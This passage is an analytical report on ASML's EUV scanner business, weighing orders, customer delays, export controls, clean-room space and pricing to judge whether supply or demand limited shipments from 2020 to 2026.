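Shortages can inflate the order book. If a chipmaker needs 10 scanners but expects ASML to deliver only two-thirds of what each customer orders, it has a reason to order 15. If every customer does this, orders exceed real demand by half. When the shortage ends, customers cancel the excess or stop ordering until they have used it up.

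Padding orders is harder in the EUV market than in most others. A buyer of ordinary components can place the same order with two suppliers and cancel the slower one, but ASML has no competitor in EUV. ASML also sees its customers' fab plans well before they order, so a chipmaker that asked for 15 scanners for a clean room with space for ten would have to justify the request. Some padding is still possible, but probably on a modest scale.

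Ordering early is a more likely distortion, and it requires no bluffing. Suppose chipmakers want 50 scanners every year and normally order them one year ahead. When they expect the wait to grow to two years, they have to order both next year's scanners and those for the year after, so ASML receives 100 orders that year instead of 50. When the expected wait shrinks back to one year, the chipmakers already have their next 50 scanners on order, so they order none for a year. Bookings go from 50 to 100 to zero, although the chipmakers' demand has not changed.

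Early ordering probably exaggerated both the boom of 2021 and 2022 and the slump after it. In those two boom years, EUV bookings came to about €27.8 billion and EUV sales to €13.3 billion. Chipmakers that had by then secured scanners for 2023 and 2024 had less reason to order in 2023, even if their plans had not changed. The fall in bookings is therefore weaker evidence of falling demand than it looks. But if early ordering were the only cause, ASML would have kept delivering near its capacity while it worked through the backlog. Its EUV sales fell from 53 scanners in 2023 to 44 in 2024, so chipmakers must also have wanted fewer scanners, or wanted them later.

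### How firm the orders are

A formal order doesn't guarantee that a scanner will be delivered on the agreed date or that the customer will keep it. According to BitcoinMiningStock's *ASML Holding N.V. Q1 FY2021 Earnings Call*, an automated summary of the company's April 2021 results call, ASML bought back two EUV scanners from a customer whose technology plans had slipped. ASML intended to redirect them during the year, with no net effect on its full-year revenue. If the summary is right, it suggests that other buyers were available for both machines in 2021, as one would expect in a shortage.

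The published bookings are net of cancellations, so they don't show how often customers cancelled. The €0.5 billion of EUV bookings in the third quarter of 2023 could represent orders for three scanners, or orders for eight and cancellations of five. The backlog's slow decline suggests that most customers kept their orders and took the scanners later, but new orders could have offset some cancellations.

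By October 2026 ASML had made orders more expensive to cancel. According to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026), it was demanding sizeable down payments, which Dassen described as "enough to hurt" a customer that later tried to pull out. A chipmaker that orders more scanners than it needs now has to put down money for the extra ones. ASML's demand for deposits also suggests that chipmakers needed scanners urgently and had few other options, since they would otherwise be less willing to pay. But Dassen was talking about cancellations, and a customer that asks to delay delivery by a year may lose little or nothing.

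ASML's order book in 2026 resembles its order book in 2022. In September 2026, The Business Times' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA* reported that ASML's low-NA scanners were almost sold out through 2027. ASML was building about 17 EUV scanners a quarter and planned to add 30% to its capacity in 2027, which implies orders for about 100 machines. It had well over 100 on order in October 2022, and new orders collapsed a few months later. A large backlog therefore does not protect ASML from a downturn, though deposits should make the newer orders harder to abandon.

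Tom's Hardware's *ASML struggling to keep up with demand for chipmaking equipment* reports that chipmakers were already looking to order scanners to be built in 2029 and 2030. ASML was holding off on accepting these orders until it had assessed how ready its customers would be and how much it could build. Dassen also explained to analysts that if ASML took orders from the first few customers to ask, it might later have to tell another that it was sold out.

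These refusals mean that the order book can understate demand as well as overstate it. An order enters the backlog only if a customer wants to place it and ASML accepts it, so the order book, like the shipment count, can be limited by either side. But not all the refused orders reflect urgent demand. A chipmaker that tries to reserve a scanner four years ahead may be planning a fab for 2030, or may only fear that competitors will reserve all the slots first.

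### What the orders imply for each year

Orders affect deliveries about a year or more later, so a year's bookings are a better guide to deliveries over the next year or two than in the same year.

There is little evidence for 2020. ASML had an estimated 49 unfilled EUV orders at the end of 2019 and about 41 a year later. It sold 31 scanners in 2020, which implies that it took about 23 new orders. New demand seems to have weakened, but ASML still had a backlog to fill, so the order figures alone don't show whether supply or demand limited shipments that year.

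EUV bookings point fairly clearly to a supply limit in 2021 and 2022, when they were about twice recognised sales. The 2022 ratio is about 1.6 if it includes all 54 scanners shipped that year, rather than only those recognised as sales. Early ordering explains some of the excess, but chipmakers order early because they expect to wait for delivery.

ASML entered 2023 with a long backlog of orders, and most of the scanners it delivered that year must have been ordered earlier. New orders were below sales in each of the first three quarters. This is consistent with supply limiting shipments early in the year and demand limiting them by the end, although the bookings don't show when the change happened.

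Orders in 2024 are consistent with demand having limited EUV shipments. EUV bookings came to about €5.1 billion in the three quarters for which EUV's share is known, compared with EUV sales of €8.3 billion for the full year. EUV would have had to make up almost 60% of bookings in the remaining quarter, the second, for the year's orders to match sales. The weak orders of 2023 and 2024 also help to explain why EUV deliveries recovered only to 48 scanners in 2025. Record orders at the end of 2025 came too late to affect that year's deliveries, so demand probably limited shipments for at least most of 2025 as well.

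Those orders matter for 2026 and 2027. ASML's low-NA scanners are nearly sold out through 2027, customers are paying deposits, and ASML is declining orders for 2029 and 2030, so supply is by far the most likely limit on shipments in the second half of 2026. ASML's order book can't show how many more scanners chipmakers would take if ASML could deliver them, because the company no longer publishes quarterly bookings and is turning some orders away.

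## Delays by Intel, Samsung and other buyers

ASML lowered its EUV forecast in July 2023 and again in October 2024 because customers wanted their scanners later. These delays help explain how ASML could hold an order book worth about two years' sales while delivering fewer scanners than it could probably build. They are weaker evidence about demand for chips, because a chipmaker may postpone a scanner if its chips aren't selling, its fab isn't finished, or a competitor has won the customers it was counting on.

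### From about 60 scanners to 52 in 2023

The chip market was already weak at the start of 2023, and some chipmakers had cut their investment plans, but ASML still planned to ship around 60 EUV scanners. It had concluded that most customers expected any recession to be much shorter than the wait for a machine, so a chipmaker that gave up its place in the queue risked missing the recovery.

On 19 July ASML (2023) cut its planned EUV shipments by eight, to around 52 scanners, and its forecast for EUV revenue growth from 40% to 25%. Peter Wennink, then chief executive, told analysts that supply problems had affected one or two systems, which implies that customers delayed the other six or seven. He said most of the postponements were due to fabs that weren't ready, and some to uncertainty about the recovery.

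Wennink blamed a shortage of construction skills. Builders in Taiwan and South Korea had learned over decades how to build a €20 billion fab, but chipmakers were now building in many other places. DIGITIMES quotes him as saying there were skills problems in both Taiwan and the United States. The day after ASML's call, TSMC announced that its first Arizona fab would start production in 2025 instead of 2024 because it lacked skilled workers. TSMC didn't say how many EUV scanners this delayed.

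Unfinished buildings probably do not fully explain the delays. Chipmakers short of EUV capacity would have wanted upgrades while they waited, but customers were postponing those too, and ASML lowered its growth forecast for servicing and upgrades from 5% to roughly zero. Wennink also expected chipmakers to meet much of the new demand for AI chips in 2024 with scanners that were underused at the time.

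ASML's EUV sales fell from 53 scanners in 2023 to 44 in 2024, which also suggests that late fabs were not the only problem. Wennink thought a fab might easily run a few months late, but a delay of that length alone would have moved the six or seven postponed scanners into early 2024 and raised that year's total.

Memory makers had announced cuts earlier, in late 2022. SK Hynix said it would more than halve its 2023 investment, and Micron planned a cut of about 30%. TSMC reduced its 2022 investment from at least $40 billion to about $36 billion, partly because equipment was arriving late, and spent about $30 billion in 2023. These figures include buildings and all kinds of equipment, so the number of EUV scanners can't be calculated from them.

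Memory makers may have cut their EUV orders less than the rest of their spending. They accounted for about a quarter of ASML's EUV bookings in the last three months of 2022. In July 2023 Wennink said the leading memory makers were ordering mainly to prepare for their next generation of chips, which required EUV, and not to expand output.

### The cut for 2025

In October 2024 ASML (2024) narrowed its 2025 sales forecast from €30–40 billion to €30–35 billion, and said it expected to sell fewer than 50 low-NA scanners that year at the forecast's midpoint. It attributed the weaker EUV outlook to a slow recovery in phone and PC sales and to competition among foundries (chipmakers that manufacture other companies' designs), which had led some of them to delay new fabs.

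ASML didn't say how many low-NA scanners it had previously expected to sell, and analysts on its results call gave different figures for the cut. Didier Scemama of Bank of America put it at 20 to 25 low-NA systems, which implies an earlier figure of about 70 to 75. Francois-Xavier Bouvignies of UBS described a 15% to 20% cut in EUV. If he meant units, the earlier figure was about 60 and the cut only about ten. ASML eventually recognised revenue on 44 low-NA scanners for 2025.

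Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said that customers were delaying their fabs but still planned to build them. He told Scemama that the postponed scanners would "mathematically" move into 2026. Dassen sounded less hopeful, saying on the same call that some demand from specific customers was unlikely to materialise.

ASML's plan for 2026 seems to support Fouquet. The plan is for about 65 low-NA scanners, 21 more than the 2025 result, and that increase is close to Scemama's estimate of the cut. But AI demand grew a lot in between, and the chipmakers taking scanners in 2026 aren't necessarily the ones that postponed them in 2024.

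### Samsung in Texas, Intel in Ohio and Germany

ASML didn't name the customers behind the 2024 delays. When an analyst referred to two large ones, Dassen replied that there were more than two. *Samsung delays taking deliveries of ASML chip gear* (Reuters, 18 October 2024) identified one of them. Three people familiar with the matter said Samsung had postponed ASML deliveries for its $17 billion fab in Taylor, Texas, because it hadn't yet won any major customers for the plant. Two of them said the delay included EUV scanners, and one said these had been due earlier in 2024. The number of scanners is unknown.

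The account relies on anonymous sources, since Samsung and ASML declined to comment, but it fits Samsung's public plans. In April 2024 Samsung had moved the start of production at Taylor from 2024 to 2026. Reuters also reports that Samsung was holding off on orders to other suppliers for Taylor and delaying investment in new foundry lines at Pyeongtaek, South Korea. Samsung's share of the foundry market had fallen by eight percentage points in five years, to 11%, while TSMC's had reached almost 62%.

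Reuters linked Samsung's slower expansion to a one-third fall in ASML's sales to South Korea, to €889 million, in the third quarter of 2024. This evidence is weak. In the next quarter, according to ASML, South Korea accounted for 25% of system sales, or about €1.8 billion. A few expensive machines can change a country's quarterly sales that much, and SK Hynix also buys from ASML in South Korea.

Intel's delays were more public. In August 2024 it cut its planned capital spending for 2025 to between $20 billion and $23 billion. In September it paused a €30 billion project in Magdeburg, Germany, for an expected two years. In February 2025 it delayed completion of its first Ohio fab, originally due to open in 2025, to 2030. In July 2025 it cancelled Magdeburg and slowed the Ohio project further. Fouquet's assurance that customers hadn't changed their minds about their fabs therefore soon stopped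 being true of Intel.

Intel did not publish how many EUV scanners it postponed. Its Ohio fab was due to open in 2025 and would have needed its scanners in 2024 and 2025, so the delay probably removed some deliveries from those years. Intel paused the Magdeburg project before it began building the fab, so that decision mainly reduced what ASML could expect to sell later in the decade.

High-NA deliveries may have shifted as well. Data Center Dynamics' *ASML only saw half of expected bookings in Q3 2024* (2024) says that Intel had secured all the high-NA scanners due to be made in 2024. Yet in October ASML was shipping its third high-NA scanner to a second major customer. Either Intel had not secured all of that year's output, or it gave up a delivery slot that another buyer took.

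### What each delay says about demand for chips

The causes overlap, and most of the companies involved didn't disclose how many scanners they postponed.

| Case | Most likely cause | EUV scanners postponed |
|---|---|---|
| Memory makers, late 2022 and 2023 | Weak chip sales | Unknown |
| TSMC in Arizona, 2023 | Unfinished fab | Unknown |
| All customers, ASML's cut of July 2023 | Mostly unfinished fabs, with some weak chip sales | 6 or 7 |
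| Samsung in Taylor, 2024 | No major customers for the fab | Unknown |
| Intel, 2024 and 2025 | Too few foundry customers, and weak sales of its own chips | Unknown |
| All customers, ASML's cut of October 2024 | Weak phone and PC sales, and foundries without customers | About 10 to 25 |

A buyer's delay clearly indicates weak demand for chips only when weak chip sales caused it. A chipmaker whose fab is late may have more orders than it can fill, and it will want the scanner as soon as the clean room is finished. Until then, its delay still counts as a lack of demand for scanners.

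Samsung's trouble at Taylor is harder to classify because companies that design advanced chips were still ordering them, but from TSMC. If TSMC needed one more scanner for every scanner that Samsung no longer wanted, ASML's total sales would have stayed the same.

When one foundry cuts its scanner orders, its rivals are unlikely to replace them one for one, because competing foundries partly duplicate each other's capacity. Suppose the market needs 100 units of chipmaking capacity, and three foundries each plan to build 40 in the hope of winning 40% of the market. Together they need scanners for 120 units. If one foundry gives up, the other two can cover the whole market by building an extra 20 units between them. ASML then loses orders for 20 units of capacity, although demand for chips hasn't changed. Samsung's poor yields on its 3-nanometre process add to the effect, because a foundry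 with better yields needs fewer wafers to make the same number of working chips.

Scemama asked Fouquet whether the 2024 pushouts came from weak markets or individual chipmakers' problems. Fouquet said it was both. Slow phone and PC sales had affected nearly every customer, he said, and some were also adjusting to the share of the logic market they now expected to win. He added that without AI "the market would be very sad". Weak demand for chips therefore contributed to the 2024 pushouts, but ASML's statements don't show how much.

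### Whether other buyers took the scanners

If scanners had been scarce, other chipmakers should have taken the ones that Samsung and Intel postponed, and ASML's total should not have fallen. This test doesn't require knowing why a buyer postponed. Its main weakness is that reallocation takes time, since ASML has to reassign the machine and the new buyer needs space for it.

Reassigning a scanner to another chipmaker can take less than a year, as ASML reportedly expected for the two scanners it bought back in 2021. Finding space for it takes longer if the chipmaker needs a new fab, so only those with room in an existing fab can take a scanner at short notice.

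The result for 2023 is therefore the least reliable. ASML cut its forecast in July, which left five months for other buyers to take the scanners it had removed. It recognised revenue on 53 scanners that year, about as many as the lowered forecast, so other buyers took few if any of the removed ones in 2023.

By 2024 other chipmakers had had up to a year and a half to claim the delivery slots freed by the delays, but sales of low-NA scanners fell from 53 in 2023 to 42 in 2024. Any scanners that ASML shipped in 2023 but counted as sales in 2024 would make actual deliveries in 2024 even lower.

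TSMC was the most obvious company to take Samsung's and Intel's places, since it was winning the foundry business they were losing. But ASML reports that Taiwan's share of system sales fell from 30% in 2023 to 11% in 2024, or from about €6.6 billion to €2.4 billion. Sales to the United States rose by about €1.5 billion, some of which may have gone to TSMC's Arizona fab. These figures include DUV scanners and sales to other chipmakers, and TSMC's purchases rise and fall as it equips new fabs. Even so, the drop suggests that TSMC wasn't waiting for scanners to become available.

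Memory makers may have taken some of the delivery slots opened by these delays. ASML's system sales to them rose by 44% in 2024, to €8.6 billion, although that total includes DUV machines and sales to Chinese customers. Any EUV scanners they took did not make up for the drop among other buyers.

The test is strongest for 2025, because ASML knew about the customers' delays before the year began. In October 2024, Bouvignies asked whether ASML had seen other customers "swap out" with those in difficulty. Fouquet replied that this had perhaps "not played out fully yet", and that strong AI demand should bring some movement in the coming months. Dassen said ASML could probably still deliver EUV scanners in 2025 if customers ordered them in the first quarter. ASML therefore had delivery slots available about a year ahead, but it sold only 44 low-NA scanners in 2025.

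Bouvignies also suggested that customers may have given ASML inflated forecasts during the earlier shortage. If so, some of the postponed scanners were ones nobody had firmly needed, and no other buyer was waiting to take them.

ASML sold 53, 44 and 48 EUV scanners in three consecutive years, which is hard to explain if chipmakers were ready to install more. The test can't detect chipmakers that wanted more scanners but had no room for them. A company that decided in mid-2023 to build a fab for the freed scanners would not have finished it before mid-2025.

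### Chinese demand

ASML found other buyers for delayed DUV scanners in the same months that it couldn't for delayed EUV scanners. In July 2023 some customers were delaying DUV machines too, but ASML said that DUV demand still exceeded supply, because Chinese chipmakers took the machines that others didn't want. During the previous two years ASML had filled less than half of its Chinese customers' demand. China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 24% in the second, according to DIGITIMES.

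ASML raised its forecast for growth in non-EUV sales from 30% to 50%, although part of the increase came from recording some DUV sales earlier.

Export controls kept Chinese chipmakers from taking the postponed EUV scanners. IO+'s *Dutch ASML books record sales over 2022* (2023) dates the block to 2019. Every count of EUV shipments, orders and postponements therefore excludes Chinese demand.

No one knows how many EUV scanners Chinese chipmakers would have bought if ASML had been allowed to sell to them. The DUV figures suggest that they could have filled some or all of the empty places in 2024 and 2025, since they were investing to reduce their dependence on imports even while their fabs were underused. But most were building fabs for older kinds of chips that don't need EUV, partly because they couldn't buy EUV scanners. EUV sales in those years were limited by demand from the chipmakers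 that ASML was allowed to supply, rather than by world demand at the going price.

### Clean rooms in 2026

By 2026 chipmakers were trying to expand quickly but were again constrained by the space to install machines. In a translated interview in Wallstreetcn's *The computing power bottleneck has shifted from CoWoS to EUV* (2026), Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, calls clean rooms the biggest bottleneck in chip manufacturing in 2026 and 2027. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, he expects the supply of ASML's scanners to become the limit by 2028 or 2029.

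His argument is based on construction times. A fab takes two to three years to build, while a data centre takes less than one, so AI companies can add buildings and power for their chips much faster than chipmakers can add space to make them.

Patel is describing a limit on chip production, not on scanner sales, so his view is compatible with ASML's low-NA scanners being almost sold out through 2027. Chip output in 2026 depends heavily on fabs and machines that were in place by 2025, when ASML still had spare capacity. A shortage of clean rooms can therefore limit chip production in 2026 while ASML works at full capacity to equip the fabs that open next.

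Postponed deliveries would be the clearest sign that a lack of clean-room space was also limiting scanner sales. If fabs ran late and no other buyer had space, ASML would sell far fewer than the 65 low-NA scanners it planned. It sold 17 EUV systems in the third quarter, about as many as planned, so its sales show no sign of this yet. ASML evidently takes the risk seriously, because it is checking whether customers will be ready before it accepts orders for 2029 and 2030.

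The shortage of space in 2026 is partly a result of the earlier delays. A fab takes two to three years to build, so clean rooms that open in 2026 were started in 2023 or 2024, when many chipmakers were postponing investment. Some of the postponed sites can now add space sooner than new projects can, because equipping an existing building is quicker than starting a new one. Samsung, for example, aimed to finish its Taylor building by early 2025. Chipmakers without such a building might have to wait until 2028 or 2029 to install scanners in a fab they begin in 2026.

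## What EUV scanner prices show about scarcity

The average price of ASML's low-NA scanners rose by more than a quarter in 2025, when demand probably limited shipments, and barely moved in 2026, when supply probably did. If prices tracked scarcity, they would have risen more in 2026 than in 2025. The averages mostly reflect which models ASML was delivering and the terms it had agreed with customers a year or more earlier.

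### Average revenue per scanner

ASML doesn't publish a price list, but dividing its EUV system revenue by the number of systems gives an average price. Revenue for 2025 is estimated at about €11.6 billion. This adds the growth ASML reports for that year, €2.6 billion for low-NA systems and €0.7 billion for high-NA, to 2024 revenue of €8.3 billion.

| Year | EUV system revenue (€ billion) | Systems | Average, all EUV (€ million) | Average, low-NA only (€ million) |
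|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.8 | 26 | 108 | 108 |
| 2020 | about 4.47 | 31 | 144 | 144 |
| 2021 | 6.3 | 42 | 150 | 150 |
| 2022 | 7.0 | 40 | 175 | 175 |
| 2023 | 9.1 | 53 | 172 | 172 |
| 2024 | 8.3 | 44 | 189 | about 181 |
| 2025 | about 11.6 | 48 | about 242 | about 232 |
| 2026, third quarter | 4.1 | 17 | 241 | 234–241 |

The last column excludes high-NA scanners, valued at €350 million each. *ASML to Ship Multiple High-NA Tools in 2025, Expands Production Capacities* (Shilov, 2024) gives that price, and the extra €0.7 billion ASML earned from two more high-NA scanners in 2025 implies the same figure. The range for 2026 allows for one high-NA scanner among the 17.

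ASML's forecast for all of 2026 implies a similar average price. According to Benzinga's transcript, *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the company expected EUV system sales to grow by more than 45%, to at least €16.8 billion. If ASML sells 65 low-NA scanners and, as in 2025, four high-NA ones, the low-NA machines will average about €237 million each.

These averages are well above the prices in most news reports. In September 2026, Reuters put the price of a low-NA scanner at $200 million, or about €180 million, close to the average for 2024. Such round figures probably describe an older model or a basic version. The accounts are a better guide to what customers pay, although they include any options customers add.

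The average price rose sharply between 2019 and 2020, mainly because of the NXE:3400C. Shilov reported that the final version of this model would cost about 30% more than the NXE:3400B. If the nine NXE:3400Cs in the 2019 total were already sold at the higher price, the older model cost about €98 million and the new one about €127 million. If they were early versions sold at the old price, the final version would cost about €140 million. The 2020 average of €144 million is above both estimates, so ASML may have slightly raised the price of the same machine, but this is hard to establish.

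### Price per unit of output

Chipmakers buy scanners to print wafers, so the price per unit of printing capacity is a better measure than the price per machine:

change in price per unit of output = (1 + rise in price) / (1 + rise in output) − 1

ASML says the NXE:3400C raised output from 125 to 170 wafers an hour, an increase of 36%. Its price was 30% higher, so the price per unit of output fell by about 4%.

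There is no published figure for the price difference between the NXE:3600D, rated at about 160 wafers an hour, and the NXE:3800E, rated at 220. The change in the average low-NA scanner price from 2023 to 2025 can serve as an estimate if most scanners sold in 2023 were NXE:3600Ds and most sold in 2025 were NXE:3800Es.

| Change of model | Rise in price | Rise in rated output | Price per unit of output |
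|---|---|---|---|
| 3400B to 3400C, old model at 125 wafers an hour | 30% | 36% | −4% |
| 3400B to 3400C, old model at 155 wafers an hour | 30% | 10% | +19% |
| 3600D to 3800E, all 2025 sales the new model | 35% | 37% | −2% |
| 3600D to 3800E, ten of 44 still the old model | 45% | 37% | +6% |
| 3800E to 3800F | not published | 13% | unknown |

The price per unit of output fell with the NXE:3400C only if the older model was printing fewer than about 131 wafers an hour, so the result depends heavily on which speed the comparison uses for the older model. Rated speeds also overstate real output. ASML demonstrated just over 2,000 wafers a day on the NXE:3400C under a memory maker's conditions, or about 83 an hour, half the rated speed. The ratings are still useful for comparing two models if ASML measured both the same way.

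The NXE:3600D is newer than the NXE:3400C but has a lower rating, 160 wafers an hour compared with 170. This is most likely because ASML assumed a higher dose of light per wafer for the newer machine, which slows a scanner down. The ratings therefore can't show whether the rise in the average EUV scanner price, from €150 million in 2021 to €175 million in 2022, exceeded the gain in output.

The 2025 estimate also leaves out the revenue that moved from system sales to upgrades that year. For every €10 million per scanner that moved, the true price was about 4% higher than the estimated average. Adjusting for inflation has the opposite effect. If inflation is 2% a year, a nominal fall of 2% over two years is about 6% in real terms.

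Hartware's *TSMC fürchtet Milliardenkosten aufgrund teurerer ASML-Anlagen* (2026) reports that ASML has also improved overlay, the accuracy with which a scanner lines up one layer of a chip with the next, to about 0.9 nanometres. Better overlay means fewer faulty chips, so a comparison based on speed alone makes newer scanners look more expensive than they are. Overall, customers probably paid about as much for a given amount of printing capacity in 2025 as in 2023, though this estimate could easily be off by 5% or more in either direction.

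High-NA scanners don't fit this comparison because their value depends on how many layers a chipmaker would otherwise have to print in several steps. One high-NA exposure can replace two or more low-NA exposures.

### Why a shortage need not raise prices

Hartware describes ASML's pricing as value-based, meaning that the price depends on what a machine is worth to the customer rather than what it costs to build. For example, a chipmaker that needs to print 1,760 wafers an hour can buy eleven NXE:3600Ds at €172 million each or eight of the newer NXE:3800Es. The eleven 3600Ds cost about €1.89 billion, so the 3800Es are worth buying at up to about €236 million each, or a little more if the chipmaker counts the floor space saved. The average low-NA price in 2025 was €232 million.

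This calculation does not depend on how many other chipmakers are waiting, so ASML could arrive at the same price with empty delivery slots or a two-year queue. If buyers want 90 scanners and ASML can deliver 60, it can raise the price until buyers drop 30 of the orders, or hold the price and let customers wait. With five main buyers and long negotiations, ASML has mostly chosen to let customers wait.

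Prices also lag changes in the market because ASML delivers scanners long after customers order them. Hartware says orders carry fixed prices, although ASML includes inflation-related adjustments in its bookings, so the final price can still change. The 2026 averages therefore reflect many deals from 2024 and 2025, when ASML still had slots to fill.

Even prices that rise faster than costs, normally a better sign of scarcity, are unreliable evidence here. ASML's gross margin, the share of sales left after the direct costs of making and servicing its products, rose from 51.3% in 2024 to 52.8% in 2025. The company attributes part of the increase to a more favourable mix of low-NA models. ASML earned more on its newer scanners in 2025 even though it could probably have delivered more of them than customers wanted.

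Upgrades could respond sooner, because ASML can sell and install them without waiting for a new scanner. Revenue from servicing and upgrades was €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, two-thirds higher than a year earlier. ASML (2026) says strong demand for productivity upgrades lifted its gross margin to 57.5%. But upgrades are among its most profitable products, so selling more of them raises the margin even if prices don't change.

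Memory chip prices adjust quickly enough that ASML (2026), in its July results interview, could cite them as a sign that memory makers needed more supply, but scanner prices showed no comparable sign of scarcity.

### Patel's claim that ASML holds back

Patel argues that ASML has never raised its prices by more than it improved its machines, and calls it perhaps one of the most generous companies in the world. He says Nvidia and the memory makers take higher margins when their products are scarce, but ASML doesn't, even though it has no competitor.

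The two model changes in the table fit his claim on the central estimates, but not on the less favourable ones. His own figures fit less well. He says an EUV scanner cost $150 million at first and will cost $400 million by 2028, 2.7 times as much, while its capabilities have "more than doubled". Rated output will have roughly doubled, from 125 wafers an hour to 260, so better overlay and reliability would have to add about another 28% in value to match the price increase. The $400 million may also refer to a high-NA machine, since the average low-NA scanner sold for about $260 million in 2025.

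The period after the shortage of 2021 and 2022 gives him better support. Many of the scanners ASML sold in 2023 must have been ordered when customers wanted more than it could build. Yet the average price that year was slightly lower than in 2022, and the accounts don't show that ASML charged extra for scarcity in those orders. Since ASML seems not to have raised prices when customers plainly couldn't get all the scanners they wanted, its flat adjusted prices in 2025 are not evidence that they could.

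ASML hasn't explained this restraint beyond saying that prices follow value, but it has several plausible reasons. It sells repeatedly to the same few companies, and shortages are temporary. A chipmaker that had paid a large premium in 2022 would have been in a strong position to ask for it back in 2023, when ASML's new orders had collapsed. ASML also earns money from scanners long after it sells them. Servicing and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its revenue. As the only maker of such an important machine, ASML also has reason to avoid government attention.

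Customers can also respond to high prices, though only slowly. Hartware reports that TSMC plans to get more out of low-NA scanners, with better masks and multiple exposures, before it moves to high-NA. According to Reuters, TSMC questioned whether high-NA was worth $400 million, but later committed to using it from 2030. If ASML overcharged for low-NA, chipmakers could design future chips with fewer EUV layers.

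### The price increases for 2027 and 2028

In July 2026 Francois-Xavier Bouvignies of UBS asked ASML whether TSMC's complaints about the cost of high-NA meant that low-NA scanners were worth more to customers than ASML had assumed. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, answered that higher output already gave the company room to raise prices. He added that its machines were worth more "in the current environment", which gave ASML more pricing flexibility than in the past, and that it was using that flexibility. ASML can therefore include scarcity in its value-based pricing if it wants to.

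By October ASML had finished price talks with its main customers. *ASML's strong orders ease fears* (Korea Times, 2026) reports that prices will rise from 2027, with the full effect from 2028. Tom's Hardware infers from the timing that ASML is setting new prices for new machines but not for its backlog. Hartware had expected larger increases to reach deliveries only from late 2028, because most of the scanners for 2027 and many of those for 2028 were already under contract.

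ASML hasn't said how large the increases are. Boursorama's *ASML voit un potentiel de hausse des prix*, citing The Information, reports that TSMC was reluctant to accept them, while several Chinese customers had agreed to pay about 10% more for DUV machines. According to Hartware, even moderate increases could cost TSMC several billion euros. A 10% increase on 50 low-NA scanners comes to about €1.2 billion, so reaching several billion would take either a very large order or more than a moderate increase.

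The average price will rise in 2027 even if ASML charges nothing extra for scarcity. Dassen said 30% more low-NA scanners would add about 45% more wafer capacity in 2027, because ASML will have stopped selling the NXE:3600D and will be selling the faster NXE:3800F. The average scanner sold will therefore have about 12% more capacity. If the average price rose from €240 million to about €268 million, the price per unit of capacity would stay the same. The NXE:3800F could cost 13% more than the NXE:3800E without raising the price per unit of output. If it costs 20% more, that price rises by about 6%, and if it costs 10% more, it falls by about 3%.

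A clear increase beyond these levels would be the first good evidence in the price record that ASML was charging for scarcity. The evidence would be stronger if customers kept queuing at the new prices. There are already signs of this, since ASML announced in October that the talks were complete and warned that its planned output for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand. If customers know the new prices and still want more scanners than ASML can deliver, supply is limiting shipments.

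But a larger price increase wouldn't show how many more scanners customers wanted. Negotiated prices depend on bargaining as well as demand, and ASML might settle for a 10% increase when customers would have paid 50%. ASML might also want to raise low-NA prices to make its high-NA scanners look cheaper. Christophe Fouquet, the chief executive, rejected that link in July, saying there was no need to compare the prices of the two machines.

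High prices in 2028 will not prove that scanners are scarce that year, because ASML will have agreed many of those prices in 2026 or 2027. If chip demand fell in the meantime, customers might ask for later delivery while ASML's accounts still showed record prices for the scanners they did take.

### Whether higher prices would bring more scanners

ASML plans to deliver almost 50% more low-NA EUV scanners in 2026 than in 2025, at roughly the same average price. Orders and customers' forecasts led to the increase, and ASML already had a strong reason to meet them at current prices. If a €240 million scanner earns ASML's overall gross margin of about 56%, each extra one adds about €134 million in gross profit. A 10% price increase would add another €24 million, but it is unlikely to change how many scanners the factory can build next month.

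Higher prices matter more for capacity that ASML might not need. Suppose an extra delivery slot costs an invented €40 million a year to keep ready, whether or not a customer uses it. At a contribution of €134 million, the slot covers its cost if ASML expects to sell it at least 30% of the time. At €158 million, 25% is enough. A higher price therefore makes building ahead of demand less risky, but confidence that the demand will last has a much larger effect.

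ASML would also have to pass some of the money on to its suppliers. Patel says the makers of the most difficult parts, including Zeiss, haven't tried to expand as much as AI companies' plans would require. A higher scanner price gives Zeiss no reason to train more people or build more workshops unless ASML pays it more, helps fund the expansion or commits to buying the extra optics.

Higher prices would take at least a year to raise output, since that is roughly the time from ordering parts to delivering a scanner. Price increases agreed in 2026 therefore couldn't raise output much before 2028. ASML says it can make about 110 low-NA scanners that year in its existing buildings, and it is looking for ways to make more. The first phase of its new site in Eindhoven won't be finished until 2029. Faster models and upgrades can add printing capacity sooner than new production space can.

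In the meantime, a higher price would mainly affect who gets the scanners and how much of their value ASML keeps. It could end the shortage without ASML making more scanners if enough buyers dropped out, but that would probably take a very large increase. Patel estimates that scanners cost only a few percent as much as the AI data centres whose chips they print, so a chipmaker with AI customers waiting has little reason to drop out over another 10% or 20%.

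## What ASML and its customers have said about unmet demand

In 2022, and again in October 2026, ASML said that customers wanted more machines than it could make. These statements are more direct evidence than prices, because ASML knows how many machines it can build and how many its customers have asked for. But most of them also cover machines other than EUV scanners, and none gives the number of EUV scanners that customers wanted but could not get.

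| Date | ASML's claim | Product covered | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Demand was higher than production capacity | All its systems | ASML shipped 54 EUV scanners that year, just under the 55 or so it had planned |
| March 2022 | Output would have to rise by at least 50% to satisfy every customer | EUV and DUV together | By April ASML had asked suppliers whether they could support a much larger expansion |
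| April 2022 | It could ship only about 60% of that year's demand | DUV only | DUV demand still exceeded supply in July 2023 |
| April 2022 | Demand would exceed supply "well into next year" | All its systems | ASML cut its EUV forecast in July 2023 |
| April 2026 | It would avoid becoming the chip industry's bottleneck "by all possible means" | None named | Six months later ASML forecast a shortfall |
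| July 2026 | Higher output had let it meet customers' requests for more systems | Lithography systems | Three months later ASML forecast a shortfall |
| October 2026 | It could not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028 | Chip-printing tools | Not yet known |

The January 2022 claim comes from ASML's annual results, and the April 2022 claim comes from its first-quarter call. The March claim is in Svět hardware's *Financial Times*, a Czech summary of an interview that Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, gave to the newspaper of that name. Khaleej Times quotes the April 2026 promise. *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* (LaPedus, 2026) quotes the July statement, and Sterling and Vifflin (2026) report the October one.

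### The shortage of 2021 and 2022

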